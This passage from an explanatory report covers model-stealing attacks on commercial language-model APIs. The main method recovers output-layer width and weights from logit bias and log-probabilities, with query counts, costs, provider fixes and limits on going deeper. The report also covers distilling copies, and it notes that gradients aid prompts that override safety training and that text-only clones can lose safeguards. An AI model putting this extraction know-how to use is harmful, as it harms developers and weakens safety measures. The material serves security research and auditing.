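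The paper's abstract gives an estimated cost of under $2,000 for extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo. This figure is for the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much for about the same number of queries. Part of the difference probably comes from the seven extra tokens that the API added to every gpt-3.5-turbo query, which matter when the query is only a token or two long.

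Time could be as much of an obstacle as money. Finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model. Recovering a GPT-3.5 matrix would take an estimated 400 million queries at most, or about 46 days for an account limited to 100 queries per second.

Carlini and colleagues also used the scores from ada and babbage to determine that both models use LayerNorm. They couldn't do the same for GPT-3.5 because they had deleted its data before they thought of the test.

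The researchers also considered GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 vulnerable, since both APIs offered the settings the attack needed. But they report no dimension or matrix for either model, so the claim is based on how the APIs worked, not on a completed extraction.

### An independent estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues used much the same method on another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, called 0125, between 1 and 19 February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 output vectors for less than $1,000.

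The researchers first had to handle an API that could return different log-probabilities for the same query. One possible cause is that OpenAI ran several copies of the model on different hardware, with small rounding differences between them. Combining scores from two copies in one vector would have corrupted it. To tell the copies apart, the researchers left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. Biasing other tokens shifts both log-probabilities equally, so the gap between them stays the same and identifies the copy that answered. In the toy model, one copy might always give "Paris" a log-probability 2.000 higher than "Lyon", while another gives it one 2.001 higher.

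With four copies, this precaution raised the average number of queries per vector from 25,000 to about 133,000. Each query could reveal only three new tokens instead of four, and answers from several copies had to accumulate before any one copy's scores made a complete vector.

The singular values of these vectors dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096. They argued that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty vectors can only raise the apparent dimension. For example, 504 faulty vectors would make a model with 4,096 dimensions look like one with 4,600.

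The figure of 4,096 is therefore a fairly uncertain interpretation of the measurement, since it requires about one vector in twelve to have been faulty. Many models also have widths that aren't powers of two, including OpenAI's babbage-002, whose width of 1,536 is three times 512. The measured range includes 4,608, which is nine times 512. The data do support an upper limit of about 4,650. Carlini and colleagues' figures can't settle the question because they were withheld and concern other versions of the model.

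### Disclosure and the changes of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They had a working version in November, and in December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, along with several others that might be vulnerable to a variant. They waited 90 days before publishing, the period security researchers customarily give a company to fix a problem.

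OpenAI, where one of the paper's authors worked, approved the extraction of its models' last layers beforehand and helped check the results. Carlini and colleagues deleted all data from the attack afterwards. They published the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had deprecated them, but withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request.

Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

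Two customers described the change on OpenAI's user forum. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, one found that logit bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. The other reported in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that the API had also begun to return the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five.

In the toy model, a customer who adds 10 to "seven" now gets "seven" as the answer, but the top-two list still contains "Paris" at −0.176 and "Lyon" at −2.176. Expanding the list to 20 tokens doesn't restore the attack, because the customer can no longer choose which tokens are on it.

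Attackers also can't get a rare token's log-probability by forcing the token into an OpenAI model's answer. APIs usually return the log-probability of the token the model produced, but according to OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, its API returns −9999.0 instead if that token isn't among the 20 most likely.

An attacker could still have used logit bias and looked only at the text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much when the two settings can't be combined. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would then have cost about $8,000 instead of $800, and recovering its last layer about $80,000. These sums would deter a casual attacker but do little to deter a large competitor. The competitor would still have to send hundreds of millions of queries or more without being noticed.

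### What commercial APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the GPT-3.5 models used in these experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 on 28 September 2026 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 on 23 October 2026. The costs above, which date from 2024, are therefore a poor guide to what an attack on a current model would cost.

OpenAI still lists the logit-bias and log-probability settings for its Chat Completions API, with a limit of 20 log-probabilities per position, but support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without working through the problem first. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, don't, so customers get no log-probabilities from those two. Developers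 don't have to remove the logit-bias setting, though this doesn't prove that every model accepts it.

OpenAI may have restricted log-probabilities for reasons unrelated to model stealing. Under the same condition, it also makes developers remove two sampling settings, temperature and top_p, which reveal far less about a model's internals than log-probabilities do.

In July 2025, Google officially introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. Some later models no longer return them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that log-probability requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer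 forum whether this was a fault or a decision. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but these two agree.

Google has also limited how often customers can request log-probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, one user of earlier Gemini models quoted an error message about a daily limit on these requests, which the user had reached after three calls. A limit close to that low would make an attack that needs millions of queries impossible from a single account.

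The two 2024 papers appear to contain the only published measurements of a production model's width or last layer by this method. Later work has extracted other things from commercial APIs. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describes the recovery of hidden reasoning text, rather than weights or logits, from frontier models.

These restrictions affect auditors as well as thieves. In 2024, an auditor could buy log-probabilities for OpenAI's leading models like any other customer. OpenAI doesn't offer them to ordinary customers for GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor who wants them needs a special agreement with the company.

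### Why an audit interface changes the cost

Nearly all the cost of the public attack came from reconstructing output vectors from top-k answers. An auditor who receives full output vectors skips this step and needs only slightly more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this cuts the number of queries from about 102 million to about 4,100. At Finlayson and colleagues' estimated price per query, the cost would fall from $512 to about two cents. The vectors would take up about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

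More limited interfaces can also greatly reduce the number of requests needed. An auditor who can request log-probabilities for 128 named tokens at a time, as vLLM allows, needs 33 requests per prompt to cover more than 4,096 tokens. Finding the width of the same model would then take about 135,000 requests, without any logit bias, compared with about 4.2 million using the four-token method on a public API.

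Someone with full vectors could also recover new ones from the public API with fewer queries. Once they know the subspace in which the model's outputs lie, about h scores determine the rest of any new vector. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that this cuts the queries needed for each new vector from 25,000 to about 800 on an API that allows the top-5 attack. For an API with logit bias but no log-probabilities, their formulas give a reduction from about 800,000 to about 33,000. They point out that whoever finds the subspace can publish it for others to use. An auditor's stored vectors would therefore remain sensitive after the audit, for as long as the developer keeps using the same last layer.

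A developer might notice the attack through the public API because it required millions of queries, most of them with unusual logit biases. Ordinary testing with access to full logit vectors would not produce this unusual traffic.

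## How much of the model does the stolen layer give away?

The layer Carlini and colleagues recovered is a very small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, the output projection matrix W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries (about 262 million), or 0.4% of the model's parameters. The share is larger in small models and in models with large vocabularies, as the dimensions of two other models in Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper on the ellipse show.

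| Model | Hidden dimension | Vocabulary size | Entries in W | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 50,304 | 26 million | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 1,051 million | 1.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate what the attacker gets, because the matrix G remains unknown. For LLaMA 65B, G has 67 million entries, about a quarter as many as W, which leaves the attacker with 195 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model.

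### What the unknown matrix hides

In the toy model with tokens A to D, the true rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the attacker recovered (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). In both sets, the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B, and the row for D is the row for A minus the row for B. Linear relations like these carry over to the recovered rows whatever G is.

The recovered rows don't preserve the lengths of the true rows or the angles between them. The true rows for A and B both have length 1 and are at right angles. The recovered rows have lengths of about 3.2 and 2.2 and are 45 degrees apart. An attacker therefore can't use the angle between two tokens' recovered rows to judge how similarly the model treats those tokens.

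Someone who narrowed G down to a rotation would recover the lengths and angles, and could analyse the layer further. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes one such analysis, which needs only W and the list of tokens. It applies the singular value decomposition to W, and each resulting direction gives every token a score. The model makes the highest-scoring tokens most likely when its hidden vector points in that direction. A rotation leaves these scores unchanged, but a general G scrambles them. For a large model this is still mostly a theoretical risk, since fitting the ellipse would take far too long with known methods.

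Carlini and colleagues mention another way to remove the ambiguity. A weight stored in 4 or 8 bits can take only a few values. Infinitely many matrices W · G fit the logits, but only the right one should consist entirely of permitted values. An attacker who found it would have a nearly exact copy of W. The search is NP-hard in general, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case, but particular cases could be easier.

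The layer reveals more if the model is "tied", meaning it uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors. The attacker then also has the model's first layer, with the same ambiguity. In an untied model, the input vectors are separate parameters. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in several such models, so knowing one vector is little help in predicting the direction of the other. The tokens could still be arranged similarly relative to each other in both sets, because rotating a whole set of vectors can make each one orthogonal to its original without changing the angles between them.

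### How well width predicts size

A developer might care more about the width than about the weights in W, if the width gave away the total size of the model. For a dense transformer, in which every token passes through all the layers' weights, a simple count shows how the two are related. Each layer contains an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the standard design, the attention block has four h-by-h matrices and the feed-forward block has two matrices of h by 4h. Together they have 12h² weights, so

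parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × h²

which leaves out W and the input vectors. With h = 8,192, each layer has about 805 million weights. A model of this width would have about 32 billion parameters with 40 layers and 97 billion with 120. LLaMA 65B has 80 layers, for which the formula gives 64 billion.

The width fixes the size of a layer, but the attacker has to guess how many layers there are. Developers' habits make the guess easier. Llama 3 70B, for example, has the same width as LLaMA 65B and nearly the same number of parameters. The attacker can also estimate the model's size without logits. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attempts to do this for hosted models by comparing their benchmark results with those of models of known size. Combining such an estimate with the width would be better than using either alone.

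Widths can also show how a developer's models differ. OpenAI's babbage has a width of 2,048 and babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. If both had the same number of layers, babbage-002's layers would contain 56% as many weights as babbage's.

The formula fails for mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward block with several parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A model with a width of 8,192, 80 layers and eight full-sized experts per layer has 4h² + 8 × 8h² = 68h² weights in each layer. That is about 365 billion in total, compared with 64 billion for a standard model of the same width and depth. The width and the shape of W are the same in both models, so the attack can't distinguish them. Experts can also be smaller than a standard feed-forward block, which adds another unknown.

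### Why the attack stops at the last layer

After recovering W · G, an attacker can calculate the hidden vector for any output, up to the same unknown matrix. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to repeat the attack on the layer below by treating these vectors as its outputs, because the layers below are not linear.

The attack on W relied on outputs adding up in the same way as inputs, and a single function that lacks this property is enough to prevent it. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns 3 into 3 and −3 into 0. The two outputs add up to 3, but the two inputs add up to 0, which the function leaves at 0. The attacker also doesn't know what went into the layer below. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running total, and the attacker sees only the final total after normalisation.

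Researchers have recovered whole networks of a simpler type, whose neurons use a function called ReLU. These networks are linear except at the points where a neuron switches on or off, and attackers can search for these points and calculate the weights from them. According to Carlini and colleagues, these methods fail on production language models for several reasons. The models accept only tokens, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input. They also use functions other than ReLU, include attention and normalisation, are far larger, and produce outputs with limited precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports much the same limits two years later. The fast versions of these attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on relatively small or simple ReLU networks.

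Khilar argues that the obstacle is more fundamental than the lack of a good method. The argument rests on toy networks with a small non-linear block below the last layer. In one, the hidden vectors have 64 entries, but the inputs to the block vary in only eight directions. Khilar changed how the block's first matrix treats the other 56 directions, and the outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. Of the 2,048 numbers needed to describe this matrix, 1,792 (87.5%) had no effect on anything an attacker could observe. Khilar also widened the block without changing any output by adding two neurons that cancel each other out.

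Khilar's paper is a single-author preprint, and it leaves open whether a similar result holds for real architectures. The 87.5% figure also depends on inputs that use only an eighth of the available directions. In the larger models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the final hidden vectors used practically all of them. If the same is true of the vectors between the layers, much less of each matrix would be free to vary. More importantly, a thief who wants a working copy doesn't need the original weights, because any of Khilar's equivalent blocks would give the same outputs. The result limits what an attacker can learn about the exact weights, but it doesn't show that finding an equivalent network is hard.

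The toy networks also showed that counting dimensions misses some information about the layers below. Hidden vectors can lie on a curved surface that has fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane. In one network, the standard attack counted 40 dimensions, but Khilar examined small neighbourhoods of points and found that the surface had only seven or eight. The gap shows that a non-linear block is present and roughly how many independent quantities pass through it. This alone is not enough to recover the block's weights.

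### Attacks that went deeper with more access

Two studies from 2026 recovered inner parts of transformers, but both assume more access than logits provide.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a simple attention block exactly if they can feed it any vectors they like and read a numerical result. A single input vector receives all the attention, so the result reveals one set of weights. With two vectors, the attacker can invert the function that determines each one's share of attention, so every query gives a linear equation for the remaining weights. The number of queries grows with the square of the width, so a width of 4,096 would take about 16.8 million.

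The proof covers attention with a single "head", while language models normally run many heads in parallel. For several heads, Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that different weights can produce identical outputs, so no number of queries can identify the original weights without further assumptions. As with Khilar's blocks, this doesn't rule out making a copy that produces the same outputs.

Feed-forward blocks hold most of the weights in a standard transformer layer. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked these blocks in small image classifiers. They assumed that the attacker knows the block's design, can send any vector directly into it and receives its raw output. They changed the input slightly in many directions to measure how the output curves. The curvature is a mixture of contributions from the block's neurons,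 each of which depends on the direction of that neuron's input weights. They combined several of these mixtures to work out the directions.

For blocks with 64 inputs and 128 neurons, 8,193 queries were enough to recover the directions. The recovered directions scored 0.92 or 0.94 on average, depending on the type of non-linear function, where 1 is a perfect match. Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the remaining weights from further queries and put the copied block back into the original classifier. The classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened the attack, but making larger changes to the inputs restored most of its accuracy.

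Both attacks require direct access to an inner block, so an auditor who receives only logits can't run them on a language model. They are more relevant to the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, in which an auditor can run any analysis through an interface but can't copy the parameters. An interface that lets the auditor send chosen vectors into single blocks and read the results may reveal the parameters anyway. It is unclear how practical this would be for a large model. One round of measurements takes 2d² + 1 queries for a block with d inputs, or about 34 million when d is 4,096, and the attacker would still have to separate the contributions of many thousands of neurons.

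*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows how to recover slightly more of the last layer. Log-probabilities reveal the rows of W only relative to each other, but an attacker who can set logit biases can find the missing part from the model's choice of tokens. Computers store large numbers less finely than small ones, so the rounding after a bias is added depends on the original logit, not just its distance from the others. The method recovered the complete 512-by-64 output layer of a small model, up to G. The extra information has little value for copying, since it doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

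### What a thief could do with the layer

Carlini and colleagues write that learning this layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences, and that they don't expect to be able to steal an entire production transformer bit for bit. They are more concerned about what might follow, since by their account no one had stolen any precise information about a deployed transformer before.

They suggest two uses for the layer but leave both to future work. It might improve other attacks on the same model. It might also reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works, because an attacker could check whether fine-tuning changes the last layer.

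The most worrying possible use of the stolen layer is to attack the model's safeguards. Gradients help an attacker find prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, because they show how to change the prompt. But calculating them means working backwards from the output, and the stolen layer provides only the first step, from the logits to the hidden vector. The attacker would need all the other layers to get from there to the prompt. Log-probabilities can probably guide the search more directly, and an attacker who used them to steal the layer already has them.

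*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the risk as more serious. It considers recovering all the parameters of a model with billions of them impractical, but warns that key components alone can enable targeted attacks or give a competitor an advantage. It especially emphasizes the risk to models on phones and other local devices, where an attacker may have physical access. That differs from access through an API or in an audit.

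Researchers have shown that a stolen layer can be used to forge a model's outputs, at least for open models. Because each model's logits lie in its own subspace, an investigator can check whether a set of log-probabilities could have come from a particular model. Anyone who has recovered the subspace can make up log-probabilities that pass this check. Finlayson and colleagues did the equivalent with four families of open models (Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT OSS) by moving each model's outputs into the subspaces of the others.

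The forged outputs still failed a stricter test, which checked them against each model's ellipse. The true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The researchers imagine a law requiring developers to give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether a model had produced a harmful output. The stolen layer would make the simpler subspace test useless as evidence, but fitting a large model's ellipse remains impractical.

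Carlini and colleagues end with two open questions. The first is "how hazardous these practical stealing attacks are". The uses researchers have shown so far suggest that stealing the last layer alone does little direct harm. The second is whether such attacks "pose a greater threat to developers" than ordinary black-box access, which already allows a competitor to copy a model's behaviour by distillation. That depends on how much the scores help someone train a copy, which the size of the stolen layer doesn't measure.

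## Do log-probabilities make it easier to train a copy than text alone?

A competitor can copy a model's behaviour by distillation using only the model's text outputs, so log-probabilities add to the risk only if they make the copy better or cheaper to train. They help somewhat. In one large comparison, a student model trained with its teacher's probabilities scored about two points higher on benchmarks than one trained on the same web text without them. The gain can be larger when the teacher scores answers that the student generated. But text alone has already produced strong students, and when developers accuse competitors of distilling their models, they accuse them of collecting text.

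### What one token teaches the student

The student is a language model too, and training adjusts its weights to lower a number called the loss. When the student learns from the teacher's text, the loss at each position is

−ln q_y

where y is the token the teacher wrote and q_y is the probability the student gave it. This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use to train models on ordinary text. When the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

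KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The loss for a whole text is the average divergence over its positions.

Suppose the teacher is the toy model that completes "The capital of France is", and an untrained student gives each of the four possible tokens a probability of 25%. If the teacher writes "Paris", the student's cross-entropy loss is 1.39. The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions is 0.83. Training on either loss changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

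| Token | Teacher's probability | Push from the text "Paris" | Push from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.839 | +0.75 | +0.59 |
| Lyon | 0.114 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| a | 0.042 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| seven | 0.006 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Training on text alone penalizes "Lyon" as much as "seven". From the distribution, the student also learns that "Lyon" is the most plausible wrong answer.

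Someone with only text access could find this out by asking the same question many times, since the training updates from sampled answers average out to the update from the full distribution. But "seven" comes up only about once in 180 answers, and estimating its probability to within about 10% would take about 17,600 answers. The log-probabilities give it exactly after one query. Unlimited sampling would eventually reveal everything they contain, so their advantage is that a thief needs fewer queries and less training data.

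*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) measures what the logits add using conditional mutual information, which is the amount of information they give about the input to someone who already knows the correct answer. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" both lead to "Paris", but the next most likely tokens probably differ, and a student model can learn from them how the two prompts differ.

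More information isn't always easier to learn from. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, distinguishes between token-level distillation, which matches the teacher's distribution at each step, and sequence-level distillation, which aims to copy whole answers. There are far too many possible answers to compare their probabilities directly, so in practice sequence-level distillation uses simpler targets, such as answers the teacher has generated. According to the review, these targets are often less ambiguous.

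A thief who has log-probabilities has little need for raw logits. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) notes that softmax turns the logits of most unlikely tokens into probabilities close to zero, so the teacher gives nearly the same training signal for all of them. A loss that compares logits directly avoids this, but a student can learn the same differences between tokens from log-probabilities.

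### How much the distribution adds to web text

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues at Samsung, 2025) measured the benefit during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The students had 3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. One student learned from the text alone, while the others read the same text but learned from the probabilities that Llama 3 8B gave at each position.

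| What the student learned from | Loss | Benchmark score | Score after instruction tuning | Score from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 probabilities | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 probabilities | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| 12 randomly sampled tokens | 2.35 | 57.5 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

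The full distribution added 1.9 points to the average benchmark score. After further training to follow instructions, the gain was 3.9 points. The last column shows a gain of 2 points when a much larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) judged the students' written answers.

Results from smaller students give an estimate of how much extra text the gain is worth. Students with 300 million parameters scored 40.4 after training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, and 42.1 with the full distribution of a 3-billion-parameter teacher. With ten times as much web text and no teacher, they scored 45.0. If scores rise by the same amount each time the data doubles, using the full distribution was equivalent to training on about 2.3 times as much text. Random samples of the distribution did slightly better, with a score of 43.0, which is equivalent to about 3.7 times as much text. Either way, a competitor with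 plenty of text could have made up the difference without the teacher.

At each position, Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens at random from the teacher's distribution until they had, on average, 12 different ones. With their settings, every draw counts equally, so the student's target is how often each token came up. A customer who can see only text could collect the same data by repeatedly asking for the next token after the same passage. Even an average of 2.4 different tokens closed two thirds of the gap in loss between the small student trained on web text and the one trained on full distributions. The obstacle is the number of requests, since a training run covers billions of positions.

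The students in these experiments learned from the teacher's log-probabilities for text that other people had written. If an API returns log-probabilities only for the model's own answers, an ordinary customer would need a separate request for each position in that text, or 100 billion requests for the larger experiment. One request is enough for a whole document if the API also returns log-probabilities for the prompt, as vLLM can and OpenAI's API once did.

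Full distributions also take a lot of space. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing them for a trillion tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary would take 128 petabytes. At that rate, the 100 billion tokens in the larger experiment would take 12.8 petabytes. Their samples of 12 tokens need only about 0.01% as many values, so a thief who can choose what to keep would store samples rather than full distributions.

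Part of the gain may also depend on first training the teacher on the students' text, which few outsiders could do with a commercial model. Without that training, the 8-billion-parameter teacher's distributions raised a small student's score only from 40.1 to 40.2. After Anshumann and colleagues trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of the students' web text, the score rose to 41.1.

The main weakness of this comparison as a measure of theft is that none of the students in the table learned from text written by the teacher. A thief without log-probabilities would train on that text rather than ordinary web text, because it already carries much of what the teacher knows. The 1.9 points therefore show how much a teacher's scores add to ordinary pre-training. The scores could add more or less to training on the teacher's own answers.

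### Why a short list can be worse than none

The top-12 student in the table had a higher loss than the student that learned from web text alone, and the toy model shows why. If the student receives only the top two probabilities, 83.9% for "Paris" and 11.4% for "Lyon", the training program must account for the missing 4.7%. The simplest method scales the two values up to 88.1% and 11.9%. The student then learns to give "a" and "seven" zero probability and to give "Paris" a higher probability than the teacher did. In a real vocabulary, the missing tokens include many that occur in text.

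When Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students on only the teacher's top-k probabilities, k had to be about 50 before this worked better than training on web text without a teacher. But they also tried a simple fix, which gives the probability outside the top k to the token that comes next in the text.

| Tokens in the list | Loss with top-k alone | Loss with the repair |
|---|---|---|
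| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 |

The loss was 2.81 with web text alone and 2.75 with the full distribution. With 20 tokens, the limit in OpenAI's API, the repair closed 73% of the gap. A developer who limits an auditor to 20 log-probabilities therefore blocks the direct way to recover the model's last layer but leaves most of the log-probabilities' value for distillation, which needs only the likely tokens.

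Inner-layer activations, which some definitions of grey-box access include, seem to add little to what a student model learns from logits. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), a student trained on stored top-k logits scored 59.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 65.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A student that also matched the teacher's hidden vectors scored 60.6% and 67.5%. One that matched only an intermediate layer scored about 4% on MMLU. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on text alone, so we can't tell how much the logits contributed to the 59.9%.

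### An attempt to clone a model from its logits

Someone who has stolen a model's last layer can also use it as part of the copy. In *Clone What You Can’t Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recovered the last layer of distilGPT-2, a small open model with 81 million parameters, from fewer than 10,000 queries. They froze this layer in their student models and trained the transformer blocks below it to match the teacher's distributions. The work took less than 24 hours of GPU time. They report that a student with as many layers as the teacher came within 7.3% of its perplexity, and they describe the result as a high-fidelity replica of a production-grade model.

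The numbers don't support that description. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. It was 1,826 for the teacher and 1,959 for the student. Anshumann and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter students, with losses of about 2.4, have a perplexity of about 11 on their own data. A teacher with a perplexity of 1,826 predicts the text very poorly, so coming close to it is not much of an achievement. The figure may also reflect a fault in the measurement.

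The reported KL divergence between the teacher and this student is 15.66, which is also strangely high. A student that had learned nothing, and gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 the same probability, would have a divergence of at most 10.8 from any teacher. If 15.66 is an average per token, the clone was further from its teacher than that untrained student would be.

For distilGPT-2, the attack also needs at least 769 logits per position. Commercial APIs return far fewer, but an auditor with full output vectors would have enough. Gharami and colleagues didn't train a student on text alone or one without the stolen layer, so their results don't show whether either the logits or the layer made copying easier.

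### When the teacher marks the student's own work

The experiments so far use existing text. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token. The reason, according to *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026), is that a student trained only on text it didn't write never practises continuing from its own mistakes, which it has to do whenever it is used.

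This method needs only one log-probability per token. Suppose the untrained student answers "seven" and gives it a log-probability of −1.39, while the teacher gives it −5.18. The difference, student minus teacher, is 3.79, and training makes "seven" less likely. If the student answers "Paris", the difference is −1.21, and training makes "Paris" more likely. The average of these differences over the student's answers is KL(q ‖ p), the KL divergence with the student and teacher swapped.

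A teacher that returns only text can correct or grade the student's answer, but it can't give an exact score for each token. Training with the teacher's logits can improve the student substantially. Alibaba's 2025 "Qwen3 Technical Report" describes an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after learning from its teachers' written answers. On-policy distillation with the teachers' logits raised its score to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct answers, reached 67.6% from the same starting point and took about ten times as much computing time.

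This is a stronger argument for caution than the two-point gain on web text, although the Qwen team was distilling its own models and could query the teachers without limit. The comparison also combines two changes, since the student both received scores and began to learn from its own answers. The relevant feature is the ability to submit a text and get back the log-probability of each of its tokens. Limiting k or banning full output vectors doesn't affect that ability.

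### Different vocabularies and hidden reasoning

A thief can use log-probabilities directly only if the student splits text into the same tokens as the teacher. Suppose the teacher has one token for "Lyon" and gives it a probability of 11.4%, while the student splits the word into "Ly" and "on". The student then has no single probability to compare with the teacher's 11.4%.

Most methods assume that the two models' vocabularies match, as *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* does. *Enhancing Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation with Contextual Dynamical Mapping* (2025) instead aligns the models' token sequences and vocabularies before computing the KL divergence. It tests this on pairs of open models, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, whose tokens match relatively poorly. So distillation is still possible when vocabularies differ, but it takes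 more work and approximation. A thief could also build a student with the teacher's vocabulary, but would then have to train it from scratch or retrain part of an existing open model.

A student model can train on a teacher's text even if the two models have different vocabularies. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to each whole sentence, which can be computed with any vocabulary. This still requires some scores from the teacher, but far fewer than a distribution for every token.

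Current models also owe much of their ability to the long reasoning they write before answering, called a chain of thought. A student can learn from these steps how to solve a problem, whereas the log-probabilities of a short final answer show only how much probability the teacher assigned to that answer and its alternatives. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, calls reasoning text a prime target for people who copy models without permission.

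Ghita and colleagues removed parts of Qwen3-32B to make smaller students, then trained these to sort financial headlines into 35 categories. The dataset had 500,000 headlines and about 2.6 billion training tokens. Some students learned from the teacher's text with a cross-entropy loss, and others learned to match the distributions given by its logits. Within each group, some students saw only the category and others also saw the teacher's reasoning.

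The content of the training data mattered most for the students' general knowledge. Data that included reasoning restored some of the knowledge they had lost when Ghita and colleagues removed parts of the model. Without reasoning, students trained on text kept their remaining knowledge, while those trained on distributions lost more. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of logits, because the text-trained students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. That alone could have protected their knowledge. The students also started as cut-down versions of the teacher, which a thief would not have.

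### What students have learned from text alone

The best-known students trained on text alone are the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek took six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. According to DeepSeek's report on R1, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8%. A model trained from the same kind of base model, but with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers, scored 47.0%.

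The base models were already good at mathematics, so not all of the students' ability came from R1. Competition mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well. Even so, the student was within about seven points of a teacher twenty times its size, which leaves little room for log-probabilities to improve the copy on this test. Log-probabilities could still have reduced the number of examples it needed.

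A text-only copy can also lack the original's safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes student models that were trained on a medical model's answers to harmless questions and closely reproduced its useful behaviour but not its safety behaviour. This can happen without anyone deliberately removing the safeguards, because harmless questions rarely lead the medical model to refuse.

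### The campaigns that developers have reported

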